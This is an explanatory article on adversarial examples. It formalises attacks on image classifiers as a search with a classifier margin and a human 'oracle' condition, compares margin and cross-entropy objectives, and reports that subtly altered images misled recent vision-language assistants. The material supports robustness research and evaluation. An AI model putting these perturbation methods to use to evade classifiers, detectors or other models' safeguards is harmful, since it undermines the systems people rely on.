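# Adversarial example generation as a constrained search: score functions, the oracle classifier and the undetectability condition

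## The search problem and the terms it uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning classifier changes its answer but people would not change theirs. The input can be a photograph, an email, a medical scan or a program file. To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches the possible changes to the input for one that meets both conditions. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, wrote this search as two inequalities, one about the classifier and one about a source of true labels, which they call the oracle. Many well-known attacks solve simplified versions of this problem.

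Anish Athalye's 2017 tutorial, *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, gives a typical case. Athalye took a photograph of a cat, which the image classifier Inception v3 labelled correctly, and had a program adjust its colour values by no more than 2/255 of their range. The result looks the same as the original, but Inception v3 gave the label "guacamole" a probability of about 99%. Athalye had picked guacamole arbitrarily from the network's 1,000 labels. Much newer systems have the same weakness. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) subtly altered images and got GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe something else, with success rates of up to 97%.

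### Vectors, scores and norms

The computer represents the cat image as a list of numbers called the input vector, x. Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide and 299 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so x contains 268,203 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier uses x to compute a score for each label, or possible answer, and the label with the highest score is its decision. The attacker's change is another list of the same length, called the perturbation η (the Greek letter eta), and the altered image is x + η. Many papers write δ or r instead of η.

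A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the 2-norm is the straight-line length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the infinity-norm is the largest absolute value. The perturbation (3, −4, 0) has a 1-norm of 7, a 2-norm of 5 and an infinity-norm of 4. All three are p-norms, defined for finite p by ‖η‖_p = (Σ|η_i|^p)^(1/p). As p grows, the largest entry makes up more of the sum, and the infinity-norm is the limit.

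The choice of norm affects both the measured size of a perturbation and how it changes a picture. Athalye limited the infinity-norm to 2/255, a little under 0.008, but all 268,203 values may move that far at once, so the same perturbation can have a 2-norm of about 4 and a 1-norm of about 2,100. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), attacks under a 2-norm or infinity-norm limit change all the pixels slightly, like a faint blur, while attacks under a 1-norm limit change a few pixels a lot, like grains of salt and pepper.

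Athalye's program searched for the perturbation using the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity rises as each entry of x rises. Here the quantity was the logarithm of the guacamole probability. At each of 100 steps, the program moved the image a short way along the gradient, then limited every value to within 2/255 of the original. The network gave guacamole a probability of about 1.5% at step 10, 56% at step 20 and 97% at step 30.

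Computing that gradient exactly requires access to the network's internal parameters. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack. Biggio and Roli assume the white-box attacker knows the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Real attackers seldom know this much, but the assumption gives an upper limit on the damage that less informed attackers could do. An attacker with less knowledge can train a substitute model on similar data, or send inputs to the real model and observe its outputs. Balda and colleagues consider only white-box attacks.

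### From spam filters to an oracle

The problem is older than its association with images. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few changes of wording could carry spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, stated the spammer's task as a minimisation. Their attacker starts from an ideal message, the email that makes the best sales pitch, and pays a price for every departure from it. If xᵃ is the ideal message, the cost of sending x instead is

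Σ a_i |x_i − x_iᵃ|,

a 1-norm with a separate weight a_i for each feature, because deleting the product's name hurts a sales pitch more than deleting most other words. The task is to find the cheapest message that the filter lets through. This attacker does not know the filter, but has one message that it blocks and one that it passes, and learns the rest by sending tests. Against a linear filter, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, the answer turns out to be simple when the features are continuous: put the whole change into the one feature with the highest ratio of filter weight to cost, and stop at the threshold.

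Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, thought that stopping at the threshold was poor strategy. They worked on malicious PDF files and on a detector whose score is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Strictly, they wrote, a file that only just crosses the boundary would do, but a defender can defeat it by shifting the threshold slightly. So they fixed a maximum distance d_max from the original file x⁰ and looked for the lowest score within it:

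minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Their g is the attacked detector's score. Balda and colleagues later used g for the oracle, which can confuse readers comparing the papers.

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the perturbation r with the smallest 2-norm such that f(x + r) = l, where f gives the network's label and l is a wrong label chosen by the attacker, and such that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. By Biggio and Roli's account, they were trying to interpret what networks learn and expected to see visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible. In their experiment with handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial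 changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero. An attacker has to search for a perturbation because its direction matters far more than its size.

None of these formulations contains a condition on the true label of the altered input. Szegedy and colleagues remark in their text that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows, and leave it there. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, regarded this as a gap. They summarised most earlier definitions in one scheme, with f₁ for the trained classifier and Δ for some measure of difference:

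find x′ such that f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′) and Δ(x, x′) < ε.

They then added an oracle, f₂, which they define as a decision process that generates the true labels for the task. For images this is often a group of human annotators. The new condition is f₂(x) = f₂(x′): the oracle gives the altered input the same label as the original. They also moved the measurement of distance. A person reading a handwritten zero pays no attention to the background pixels, so a difference in raw pixels is a poor guide to what that person would regard as a difference. Wang and colleagues therefore split the oracle into a step g₂ that extracts the relevant features and a simple decision on those features, and measured distance d₂ between the extracted features. Their final definition is

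find x′ such that f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′), d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ and f₂(x) = f₂(x′).

The distance limit does not make the last condition redundant in general, since two inputs can lie close together on opposite sides of the oracle's own boundary. (The letter g has yet another meaning here: g₂ extracts features and is not a score.)

"Oracle" is ambiguous in this literature. Papers on attacks without access to the model's parameters often use it for the attacked model, which answers the attacker's queries. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know, defines "information extraction oracles" that provide a model's parameters, scores or labels. It uses a separate function, gt, for the source of true labels, which corresponds to the oracle of Wang and colleagues.

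### The adversarial generation problem

Balda and colleagues kept the oracle, dropped the distance limit and rewrote both comparisons of labels as comparisons of scores. A first version appeared in March 2018, in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, and the fuller one in December. Let k(x) be the label that the classifier gives to the unaltered input, and write c for it. The adversarial generation problem is then: for a given x, find η such that

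L_f(x, η) = f_c(x + η) − max_{l≠c} f_l(x + η) < 0

L_g(x, η) = g_c(x + η) − max_{l≠c} g_l(x + η) > 0.

The term f_l(x + η) is the classifier's score for label l on the altered input, and max_{l≠c} picks out the highest score among all labels other than the original label c. L_f, the classifier's decision margin, is the original label's score minus that highest other score, so it is negative when the classifier scores another label above the original. The functions g_l are the oracle's scores, and L_g is the same difference computed from them, so it is positive when the oracle still chooses the original label. For the altered cat, L_f < 0 means that the network scores another label, such as guacamole, above cat, and L_g > 0 means that people still find "cat" the best description. Balda and colleagues call the second inequality the undetectability constraint, a name that covers several different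 things.

Both inequalities use the same label c, and c comes from the classifier, so the formulation assumes that the classifier labelled the original x correctly. If it had mistaken a picture of a cat for a dog, the inequalities would require a change after which people see a dog and the classifier does not, which is not the intended problem.

Given that assumption, a solution also satisfies the rival definitions of an adversarial example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three of them. Under "prediction change", the classifier's answer on the altered input must differ from its answer on the original. Under "error region", it must differ from the true label of the altered input, and under "corrupted instance", from the true label of the original. According to the paper,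 the three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and small changes don't affect the true label. The adversarial generation problem makes keeping the true label unchanged an explicit condition.

The statement allows η to be any vector, so x + η might contain brightness values that no image file can hold. Practical attacks therefore limit the range of those values, as Szegedy and colleagues did. The statement also concerns only one exact vector. In OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs*, Inception v3 classified an adversarial picture of a tabby cat as a desktop computer, but the label returned to tabby cat after a zoom of 1.002. An attacker who wants the misclassification to survive zooming or rotation has to add conditions to the two inequalities.

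### Any solution, the smallest change or the largest error

This is a feasibility problem, so every η that satisfies both inequalities is an equally good solution. The change can be obvious or invisible as long as the oracle's label stays the same, and the misclassification can be narrow or confident. There may be no solution. If there is one and the scores are continuous, there are infinitely many, because both inequalities still hold after a small enough further change to η.

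Most published attacks optimise something instead. Lowd and Meek minimised the change to the input, as did Szegedy and colleagues. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, still define an adversarial example this way, as the smallest ‖η‖_p that changes the model's output. Even the smallest such change can be so large that people would relabel the input too. Balli and colleagues, who work on CT scans, guard against this by adding the condition h(x) = h(x_adv), where h is the human readers' answers and x_adv is the altered scan. This is the oracle condition with h as the oracle, though neither of the two attacks they ran evaluates h on the altered scan.

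The other way is to maximise the error within a fixed distance. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the form now common for white-box attacks, which is to choose the perturbation with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε that maximises the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. This form has no oracle. It always has a solution, but that perturbation may not change the classifier's decision, so the attacker still has to check. Balda and colleagues describe similar problems with two standard attacks. DeepFool, which minimises the change, may produce a visible one, and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed size, may not change the decision.

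Which form is preferable seems to depend on the purpose. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial changes should be as small as possible. The smallest successful change measures how sensitive a classifier is, but a test of its security should assume an attacker who uses the full change allowed to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Their attacker maximises the best rival score minus the score of the true label, which is exactly −L_f. Their attack therefore minimises L_f, whereas the feasibility problem is solved as soon as L_f drops below zero with L_g still positive.

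### Two obstacles

Balda and colleagues concede that their problem is too general to be of direct practical use, partly because the oracle's score functions g_l are generally unknown. An attacker can show people a picture and ask what it is, but their answers do not provide a formula for g_l that a program could evaluate or differentiate at every step of a search.

The second reason is that L_f can be non-convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, so a search that always moves downhill cannot get stuck in a worse one. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already warned that descent on a detector's score could stop in a flat region far from any real data, with the score still positive and the file still classified as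 malicious.

L_f can be non-convex even when the classifier is not a neural network. If all the scores are linear and there are more than two labels, L_f is the minimum of several linear functions f_c − f_l, one for each rival label, which is in general concave. The attacker can then solve a separate linear problem for each rival label and keep any solution found. With a deep network, each of those differences may itself be non-convex, so splitting the problem this way no longer helps. Balda and colleagues instead replace L_f with a linear approximation around x, and the condition on the oracle with a norm bound, ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

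## Score functions and the decision margin

A classifier's label cannot change gradually. A slightly altered picture of a cat either keeps the label "cat" or gets another one, so the label alone gives a search program no sign of progress. Scores do change gradually, and Balda and colleagues define the decision by them. With K labels, it is

k(x) = argmax_l f_l(x),

the label with the highest score. They describe the scores as probabilities of belonging to each class, but the definition works with any real numbers. With neural networks, attackers often use the logits, the class scores before a function called softmax converts them into probabilities.

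For example, a classifier with three labels, cat, dog and fox, might correctly label a picture as a cat with scores of (2.0, 1.2, 0.5). The decision margin L_f is then 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. If a perturbation changes the scores to (1.4, 1.6, 0.3), the margin becomes 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2 and the decision changes to "dog". Neither calculation uses the fox score.

### What the sign means

L_f is negative exactly when some other label scores higher than the original label c. If L_f < 0, the highest score among the other labels is greater than f_c, so the classifier does not choose c. Conversely, if f_l > f_c for some label l, the highest score among the other labels is at least f_l, so it also exceeds f_c, and L_f < 0.

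When L_f = 0, the original label ties with a rival for the top score, and the decision depends on how the software breaks ties. Balda and colleagues use a strict inequality, so they don't count a tie as a solution. Other work counts it as a successful attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, reverses the sign of the margin and requires only that it be zero or more. The choice matters in proofs about the exact boundary between two labels, but rarely in practice, since a tiny further change usually breaks the tie. A tie between two rivals doesn't affect whether the attack succeeds. With scores (1.0, 1.5, 1.5), the margin is −0.5, and the software returns a label other than "cat" however it breaks the tie.

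### What changes the size of the margin

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change L_f, because the number cancels in the subtraction. The scores (12.0, 11.2, 10.5) still give 0.8. Multiplying every score by the same positive number scales the margin by that number but keeps its sign, so (20, 12, 5) gives a margin of 8 and the same decision.

Converting logits to probabilities also keeps the sign. Softmax computes

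p_l = exp(f_l) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

The exponential preserves the order of the scores and the divisor is the same for every label, so the probabilities rank the labels in the same order as the scores. The original three scores become probabilities of about 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, with a margin of 0.33 instead of 0.8. After the perturbation, the probabilities are 0.39, 0.48 and 0.13, with a margin of −0.09 instead of −0.2. The logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the two competing probabilities, so it can grow without limit, while a margin between probabilities always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the cat's probability from 60% to 99.97% but doesn't change the classifier's decision for any picture.

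A large margin can therefore give a false impression of safety. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested defensive distillation, a defence that divides the logits by a constant during training and drops the division afterwards, which leaves the network with much larger logits. With a constant of 100, the mean 1-norm of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Carlini and Wagner also measured how far their attack had to change a handwritten digit for the network to read it as another digit, chosen at random. The mean 2-norm of the change rose only from 1.76 to 2.2.

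The literature uses "margin" both for a difference in scores and for a distance between inputs. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) separates the two: the logit margin is the difference between scores, and the input-space margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point on the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, with scores f_l(x) = w_l·x + b_l, an exact formula connects them. The distance to the boundary with a rival label l, measured in the p-norm, is

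(f_c(x) − f_l(x)) / ‖w_c − w_l‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

In a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the maximum rate at which the difference between the two scores can change as the input moves. Suppose an input has two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the three scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), so the margin is 1. Each rival's weight vector differs from the first label's by a vector of length √2, so the boundary is 1/√2, or about 0.71, away. In a deep network the rate varies with the input, so no single divisor converts a margin into a distance.

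The logit margin may still rank inputs correctly by their distance from the decision boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if, of any two inputs, the one with the smaller logit margin is also nearer the boundary. They proved that a network has this property exactly when, for every limit ε on the size of a change, some threshold on the logit margin separates the inputs that can be successfully attacked within ε from the rest. Computing the true distances is intractable for deep networks, so they estimated them with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. They tested a range of networks trained to resist attacks, each on 10,000 small test photographs from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

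The correlation between logit margins and estimated distances to the decision boundary reached 0.86, and it was strong for all but two of the networks. Both exceptions come from papers whose training methods directly increase the distance to the boundary. In most robust networks, then, a small margin is a useful and easily computed warning that an input is close to the boundary. The definition of L_f does not guarantee this correlation, though, and the two exceptions suggest that training for robustness can weaken or remove it.

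### Aiming at a particular label

L_f describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. An attacker who wants a particular label t, as Athalye wanted "guacamole" for the cat, needs t to beat every other label:

max_{l≠t} f_l(x + η) − f_t(x + η) < 0.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the target label t outscores every other label, not just the original. If the original label is cat and the scores for cat, dog and fox are (1.0, 1.6, 1.2), fox outscores cat but the classifier outputs "dog". An untargeted attack has therefore succeeded, but one targeting "fox" has not. An untargeted attacker can still use the single difference f_c − f_l, with one rival l fixed, by taking the rivals one at a time.

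Carlini and Wagner studied targeted attacks, looking for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier give the target label. That condition was too non-linear for standard optimisation methods to handle directly, so they replaced it with an objective function that had to be zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the target label. They then minimised the size of the change plus a weight times the objective. If the objective can reach zero while the classifier still gives another label, the search may settle on a change that doesn't work, and if it stays positive once the classifier gives the target label, the search may go on altering a picture that already works.

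"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven objectives on 1,000 random cases from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the table, m_p is the highest rival probability minus the target's probability p_t, and m_z is the same difference in logits. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smoothed version of max(x, 0). The results are for randomly chosen targets and use a change of variables to keep pixel values within their legal range.

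| Objective | Zero or negative exactly when the target wins or ties? | Mean 2-norm of successful changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-entropy, shifted by a constant | No | 4.35 | 100% |
| 2. max(m_p, 0) | Yes | 3.22 | 44% |
| 3. softplus(m_p) − log 2 | Yes | 3.47 | 44% |
| 4. max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | No | 4.03 | 55% |
| 5. −log(2p_t − 2) | Undefined as printed | 3.58 | 100% |
| 6. max(m_z, 0) | Yes | 3.47 | 100% |
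| 7. softplus(m_z) − log 2 | Yes | 3.53 | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner present all seven objectives as meeting their requirement, so the second column does not come from them. The fourth objective reaches zero only when the target's probability is at least one half, but a target can win with 40% if every rival has less. The first has a similar fault, because cross-entropy depends only on the target's probability, and no fixed value of that probability marks where the target starts to win. The fifth takes the logarithm of a number that can never be positive, so the printed formula is presumably a misprint of the one they ran.

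The low average for the second objective is misleading because it covers only the 44% of cases in which the attack succeeded, and these were probably the easier ones. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer. In this column, attacks using it always succeeded, but their changes were about 25% larger than those made with the sixth objective, which Carlini and Wagner adopted.

The second and sixth objectives are equivalent tests of whether the target class has the highest score, yet the search succeeded in 44% of cases with one and in all cases with the other. An objective can therefore have the correct sign and still be hard to optimise. One obstacle is that when the network is confident, small changes to the input barely affect its probabilities.

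These results come from one search method and from networks that are now old. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) returned to a margin between probabilities and found that it outperformed existing single attacks, including those on logit margins, in tests on 29 of the most robust image classifiers then available. Their attack uses the sign of each gradient entry but not its size, which may explain why small gradients did less harm. The best form of the margin seems to depend on the search method as well as the network.

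### Why a higher loss can mean a worse attack

Many untargeted attacks use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c, instead of the margin. They maximise this loss, which rises as the original label's probability falls. With more than two labels, the loss can be higher for a picture that keeps its original label than for one that is misclassified.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example with two possible outputs for K labels, where the first label is correct:

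A = (1/K + ε, 1/K − ε, 1/K, …, 1/K)

B = (0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, 0, …, 0).

Here ε is a small number, not a limit on the perturbation. With K = 10 and ε = 0.01, output A gives the correct label a probability of 0.11 and no other label more than 0.10, so the classifier is barely right. Output B gives the correct label 0.49 and the second label 0.51, so the classifier is wrong. The cross-entropy is about 2.21 for A (−log 0.11) and about 0.71 for B (−log 0.49). An attacker who could produce either output and chose the one with the higher loss would choose A and miss the adversarial example.

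Cross-entropy contains no term for the strongest rival. Xie and colleagues point out that the reversed logit margin is a sum of two terms:

−L_f = −log p_c + log p_max,

where p_max is the highest rival probability. The first term is the cross-entropy. For A the sum is 2.21 − 2.30, or about −0.10, and for B it is 0.71 − 0.67, or about 0.04. The second term corrects for a loss that is high only because the probability is spread over many labels.

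Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a cross-entropy between log 2 and log K, where K is the number of labels, does not determine whether the answer is right. A label needs a probability above 1/K to win outright, so a correct answer can have any cross-entropy below log K. A label that loses or ties has a probability of at most one half, so a wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least log 2. The range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for 10 labels, and up to 6.91 for the 1,000 labels of Inception v3. With only two labels the range disappears, and maximising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising L_f.

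Besides the two hypothetical outputs, Robey and colleagues give a complete classifier for which exactly maximising the cross-entropy fails to find an adversarial example. It is the linear classifier above, with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, starting from (0, −1). The attacker may move by at most 0.8 in the 2-norm, and the nearest boundary is about 0.71 away, so adversarial examples exist. The cross-entropy is largest at η = (0, 0.8), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0). This move brings the correct label's score closer to both rivals' scores, but it remains the highest. The margin attack considers one rival at a time and finds η ≈ (0.57, 0.57), with scores of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57). The third label now has the highest score, although the cross-entropy is 0.92, compared with 0.97 at η = (0, 0.8).

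Cross-entropy is still a reasonable loss for ordinary training. Divided by log 2, it is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so lowering it during training forces the error down. An attacker wants to raise the error, and raising its upper bound doesn't guarantee that. Robey and colleagues conclude that attackers and defenders should optimise different functions.

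### The margin as an exact test for one input

For the attacker, they propose the negative margin, f_j(x + η) − f_c(x + η), for each rival label j. Their Proposition 1 applies to a fixed classifier and a single correctly labelled input, with perturbations limited to ‖η‖ ≤ ε. An adversarial example exists within this limit only if the largest negative margin over all rival labels and allowed perturbations is positive, in which case the perturbation that gives this maximum produces one.

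The proof depends on the sign of the maximum. If it is positive, some label j scores higher than c, so the classifier is wrong. If it is negative, c scores higher than every rival for every allowed perturbation. If it is zero, there is a tie, which the proposition counts as no adversarial example. Since the largest negated margin over all rivals is −L_f, the proposition reduces the search to minimising L_f within the limit and checking the sign of the minimum. Unlike optimising cross-entropy, this is equivalent to solving the original problem. But the original problem already uses a norm bound in place of the oracle, so the proposition does not show that people would keep the same label.

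The second half of the proposition also depends on the global maximum, which no gradient search is guaranteed to find for a deep network. A positive value is conclusive wherever the search finds it, but a negative value after a thousand steps may only mean that the search missed the global maximum.

Robey and colleagues turned the proposition into an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". It runs a separate gradient search on the negative margin for each rival label and keeps the perturbation with the highest value. They compared it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks used by public robustness leaderboards, on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8/255. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. BETA took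 30 steps from a single starting point, while AutoAttack ran for 100 iterations with five restarts. Robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack (70.78% against 70.69% on the top classifier), but BETA was on average 5.11 times faster.

This is good evidence that a simple search on the margin comes close to a much more elaborate attack. It is weaker evidence for BETA in particular, because APGD-T, an existing attack that also treats each target label separately, matched or very slightly outperformed BETA on all nine classifiers with the same 30 steps.

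A comparison on smaller networks bears more directly on cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues attacked a network trained on adversarial examples, using projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard repeated-step attack on a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. Forty steps of PGD left 45.91% of images correctly labelled, while ten steps of BETA left 43.64%. The gap was larger, about 3.5 points, for two networks trained with other robust methods. BETA needs nine searches for ten labels, so its ten steps take roughly as much computation as 90 ordinary steps. Even so, the additional failures show that PGD had missed adversarial examples within the limit. With 1,000 labels, a full BETA attack would need 999 searches per image, which makes the method much less attractive.

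They also used BETA to generate training examples. Networks trained against PGD often become less robust late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained network fell from 46.74% at its best checkpoint to 39.90% at the last, while that of a BETA-trained network fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%. BETA training had no advantage at the best checkpoints, but it made the choice of when to stop much less important.

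### Why the same margin can rank classifiers wrongly

Le and colleagues proved that choosing the classifier with the higher average margin, measured by attacking every test image, can give almost the worst possible answer.

In one framework, the attacker alters a set of data within a budget to cause the largest possible average loss. The framework allows several kinds of budget, including the usual one, in which each input may move by at most ε. For the margin, the loss is −L_f. A classifier can have a low average loss even when the attacker fools it on most inputs. Suppose classifier A keeps a margin of 0.1 on each of ten images under the strongest attack. Its average loss is −0.1 and its robust accuracy is 100%. Under the same attack, classifier B has a margin of −0.1 on nine images and a margin of 10 on the last. Its average loss is (9 × 0.1 − 10)/10 = −0.91, so it appears more robust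 than A, although the attacker has fooled it on nine of the ten images.

The proof by Le and colleagues similarly compares a classifier that is barely right everywhere with one that is right by a wide margin except at a single point, which the attacker can reach from most of the data. For any positive budget, they can choose the data and the two classifiers so that, under attack, the first makes no errors and the second has an error rate as close to 100% as they like, yet the second has the lower worst-case loss. The result covers cross-entropy and several other common losses as well as the margin.

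This is consistent with Robey and colleagues' proposition, which concerns only whether the largest negative margin is above zero for one classifier and one input. An average over inputs also depends on the size of each margin, so one very large success can outweigh many narrow failures. Comparing classifiers adds another problem, because each network's scores have their own scale. Multiplying B's scores by ten would make its average loss ten times lower without correcting any errors.

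The remedy is to count each image as an error or a success according to the sign of its worst margin, and then compute the share of errors. Le and colleagues show that a loss orders classifiers by robust accuracy for every dataset, budget and pair of classifiers only if it is a positive multiple of the error count, plus a constant that may depend on the true label.

It is less clear how often the averages are misleading in practice. The theorem allows any scoring function, and the classifiers in the proof are artificial. Le and colleagues did find a trained CIFAR-10 network that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher loss than another, but that comparison used cross-entropy, not the margin. Their own attack uses differences between scores to find nearby misclassified inputs, and error counts to measure the damage.

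## The oracle classifier

Balda and colleagues write that the oracle represents the naked eye for images, but they give no formula for its scores g_l. The condition L_g > 0 therefore requires different things depending on what one takes the oracle to be.

### Labels, domains and distributions

Wang and colleagues introduced the oracle as the source of true labels. In their definition, it is task-specific, has finite knowledge and is free of noise.

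"Task-specific" means that the oracle depends on the question being asked about an image. The CT scans that Balli and colleagues used show an acrylic block with small cylindrical inserts, so whether a scan contains an insert is a physical fact. But their network is meant to reproduce the judgement of human readers, who graded each scan from 0 (no object) to 3 (certainly an object). Its oracle is therefore the readers, even where they miss an insert. A network meant to find the inserts themselves would need a different oracle for the same scans.

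"Noise-free" presumably means that an input has one definite label, however often anyone asks. Wang and colleagues leave noisy oracles to future work.

The argument for splitting the oracle into a step that extracts features and a simple decision draws on findings from neuroscience. On this account, humans recognize objects through a series of brain areas that each re-represent the image. At the last area, a simple rule is enough to pick the category, such as comparing a weighted sum of signals with a threshold. Two different images can therefore be at distance zero for the oracle if they differ only in features that it does not use. A spammer can exploit this by adding words in a font too small for a reader to notice, which a filter will still count.

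An oracle of this kind has to label every possible input, including pictures of static. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) restricts the oracle o to a set O of images that look realistic to people, while the classifier f accepts any image. The paper then defines two kinds of adversarial example. A perturbation-based adversarial example lies within ε of a test image that the classifier labels correctly. The oracle gives both images the same label, but the classifier gets the altered one wrong. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x in O with o(x) ≠ f(x). It needs no original, so an attacker could make a new stop sign instead of putting stickers on an old one. This definition is broad enough to include ordinary test photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

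To make such images, Song's team trained a generative model, a network that turns random numbers and a chosen label into a picture, then searched for random numbers that produced pictures a target classifier got wrong. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled each picture, and their majority vote served as the oracle. Workers could click "N/A" if a picture did not look legitimate or fitted no label. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official label.

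One of the target classifiers had a mathematical guarantee that, for 94.2% of test digits, no change within ε = 0.1 could cause an error. It misclassified all the pictures generated against it, and people confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The guarantee still holds because it covers only small changes to existing digits. People confirmed only 57.3% of the pictures meant as a 1, compared with more than 80% for every other digit. With 1,000 pictures per digit, skipping the human check would have produced over 400 false successes on the 1s alone.

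*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) replaces the single label with P_H(y|x), the distribution of labels that human annotators give to image x. The oracle's decision is the most frequent label, argmax_y P_H(y|x). A successful attack leaves that label unchanged and makes the classifier output a different one. *SCOOTER* also requires, as a separate condition, that people do not perceive the image as modified. This definition of the oracle allows for disagreement between people and suggests a candidate for g_l.

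### Vote shares as scores

One can always define scores for the oracle by setting g_l to 1 for the label the oracle gives and to 0 for all others. L_g is then 1 when the oracle still gives the original label and −1 when it does not, so it has the correct sign, which is all the adversarial generation problem requires. But these scores change only when the label changes, so they cannot guide a search. A useful g_l would have to change gradually and be measurable.

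P_H comes closest. If g_l(x) is the share of a panel that votes for label l, then L_g is the original label's share minus the largest other share. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, use almost the same quantity. Their label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of the assigned label) + (largest other share),

or 1 − L_g if the assigned label is the original one. It is 0 when the panel is unanimous, 1 when the assigned label ties with another, and 2 when everyone votes for the same other label. For small photographs the votes already exist: Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, published CIFAR10H, which gives the full distribution of human labels for every image in the CIFAR-10 test set.

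Suppose all 50 members of a panel label a picture "cat". L_g is 1, and the true label is beyond dispute. If an attacker makes the animal slightly less catlike, all 50 will probably still vote "cat". L_g then stays at exactly 1, which gives a search no slope to use. Very confident probabilities cause the same problem in a search on L_f.

Ambiguous images cause a different problem. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately made digits that people disagree on. In one method, they steered an image generator so that one classifier would confidently read the result as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. They then asked people which digit they saw. After exclusions, the dataset has 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images, or about six answers per image. One example is a digit that some people may read as a 3 and others as a 5.

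Suppose that 55% of all people would read such a digit as a 3 and 45% as a 5, so that the true L_g for "3" is 0.1. A panel of six people picked at random would give "3" a majority 44% of the time, tie 30% of the time, and give "5" a majority 26% of the time. An attacker who showed the same unaltered image to two panels could easily conclude that its true label had changed.

More voters would measure the 0.1 more precisely, but even a perfect measurement can leave the true label in doubt. If 40% of people vote "cat", 35% "dog" and 25% "fox", L_g is 0.05 and the undetectability condition holds, although most people reject "cat". An attacker who gets the classifier to answer "dog" has caused an error that 35% of people would also make. Real test sets contain such images. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023), which analyses the CIFAR-10 votes, describes an ambiguous cat that the majority still labelled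 correctly, and a picture labelled "deer" whose annotators did not agree at all and could not recover the label.

Some of this disagreement seems to be stable. Wei and colleagues trained networks to predict the answers of people in general, then trained a separate version for each participant. The individual versions were about five percentage points more accurate at predicting their own participants' answers. Accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people, and the gains were largest on the images that divided opinion most. If people differ consistently, a bigger panel will not produce a single human oracle for these images, because each person has their own L_g and its sign can differ between people.

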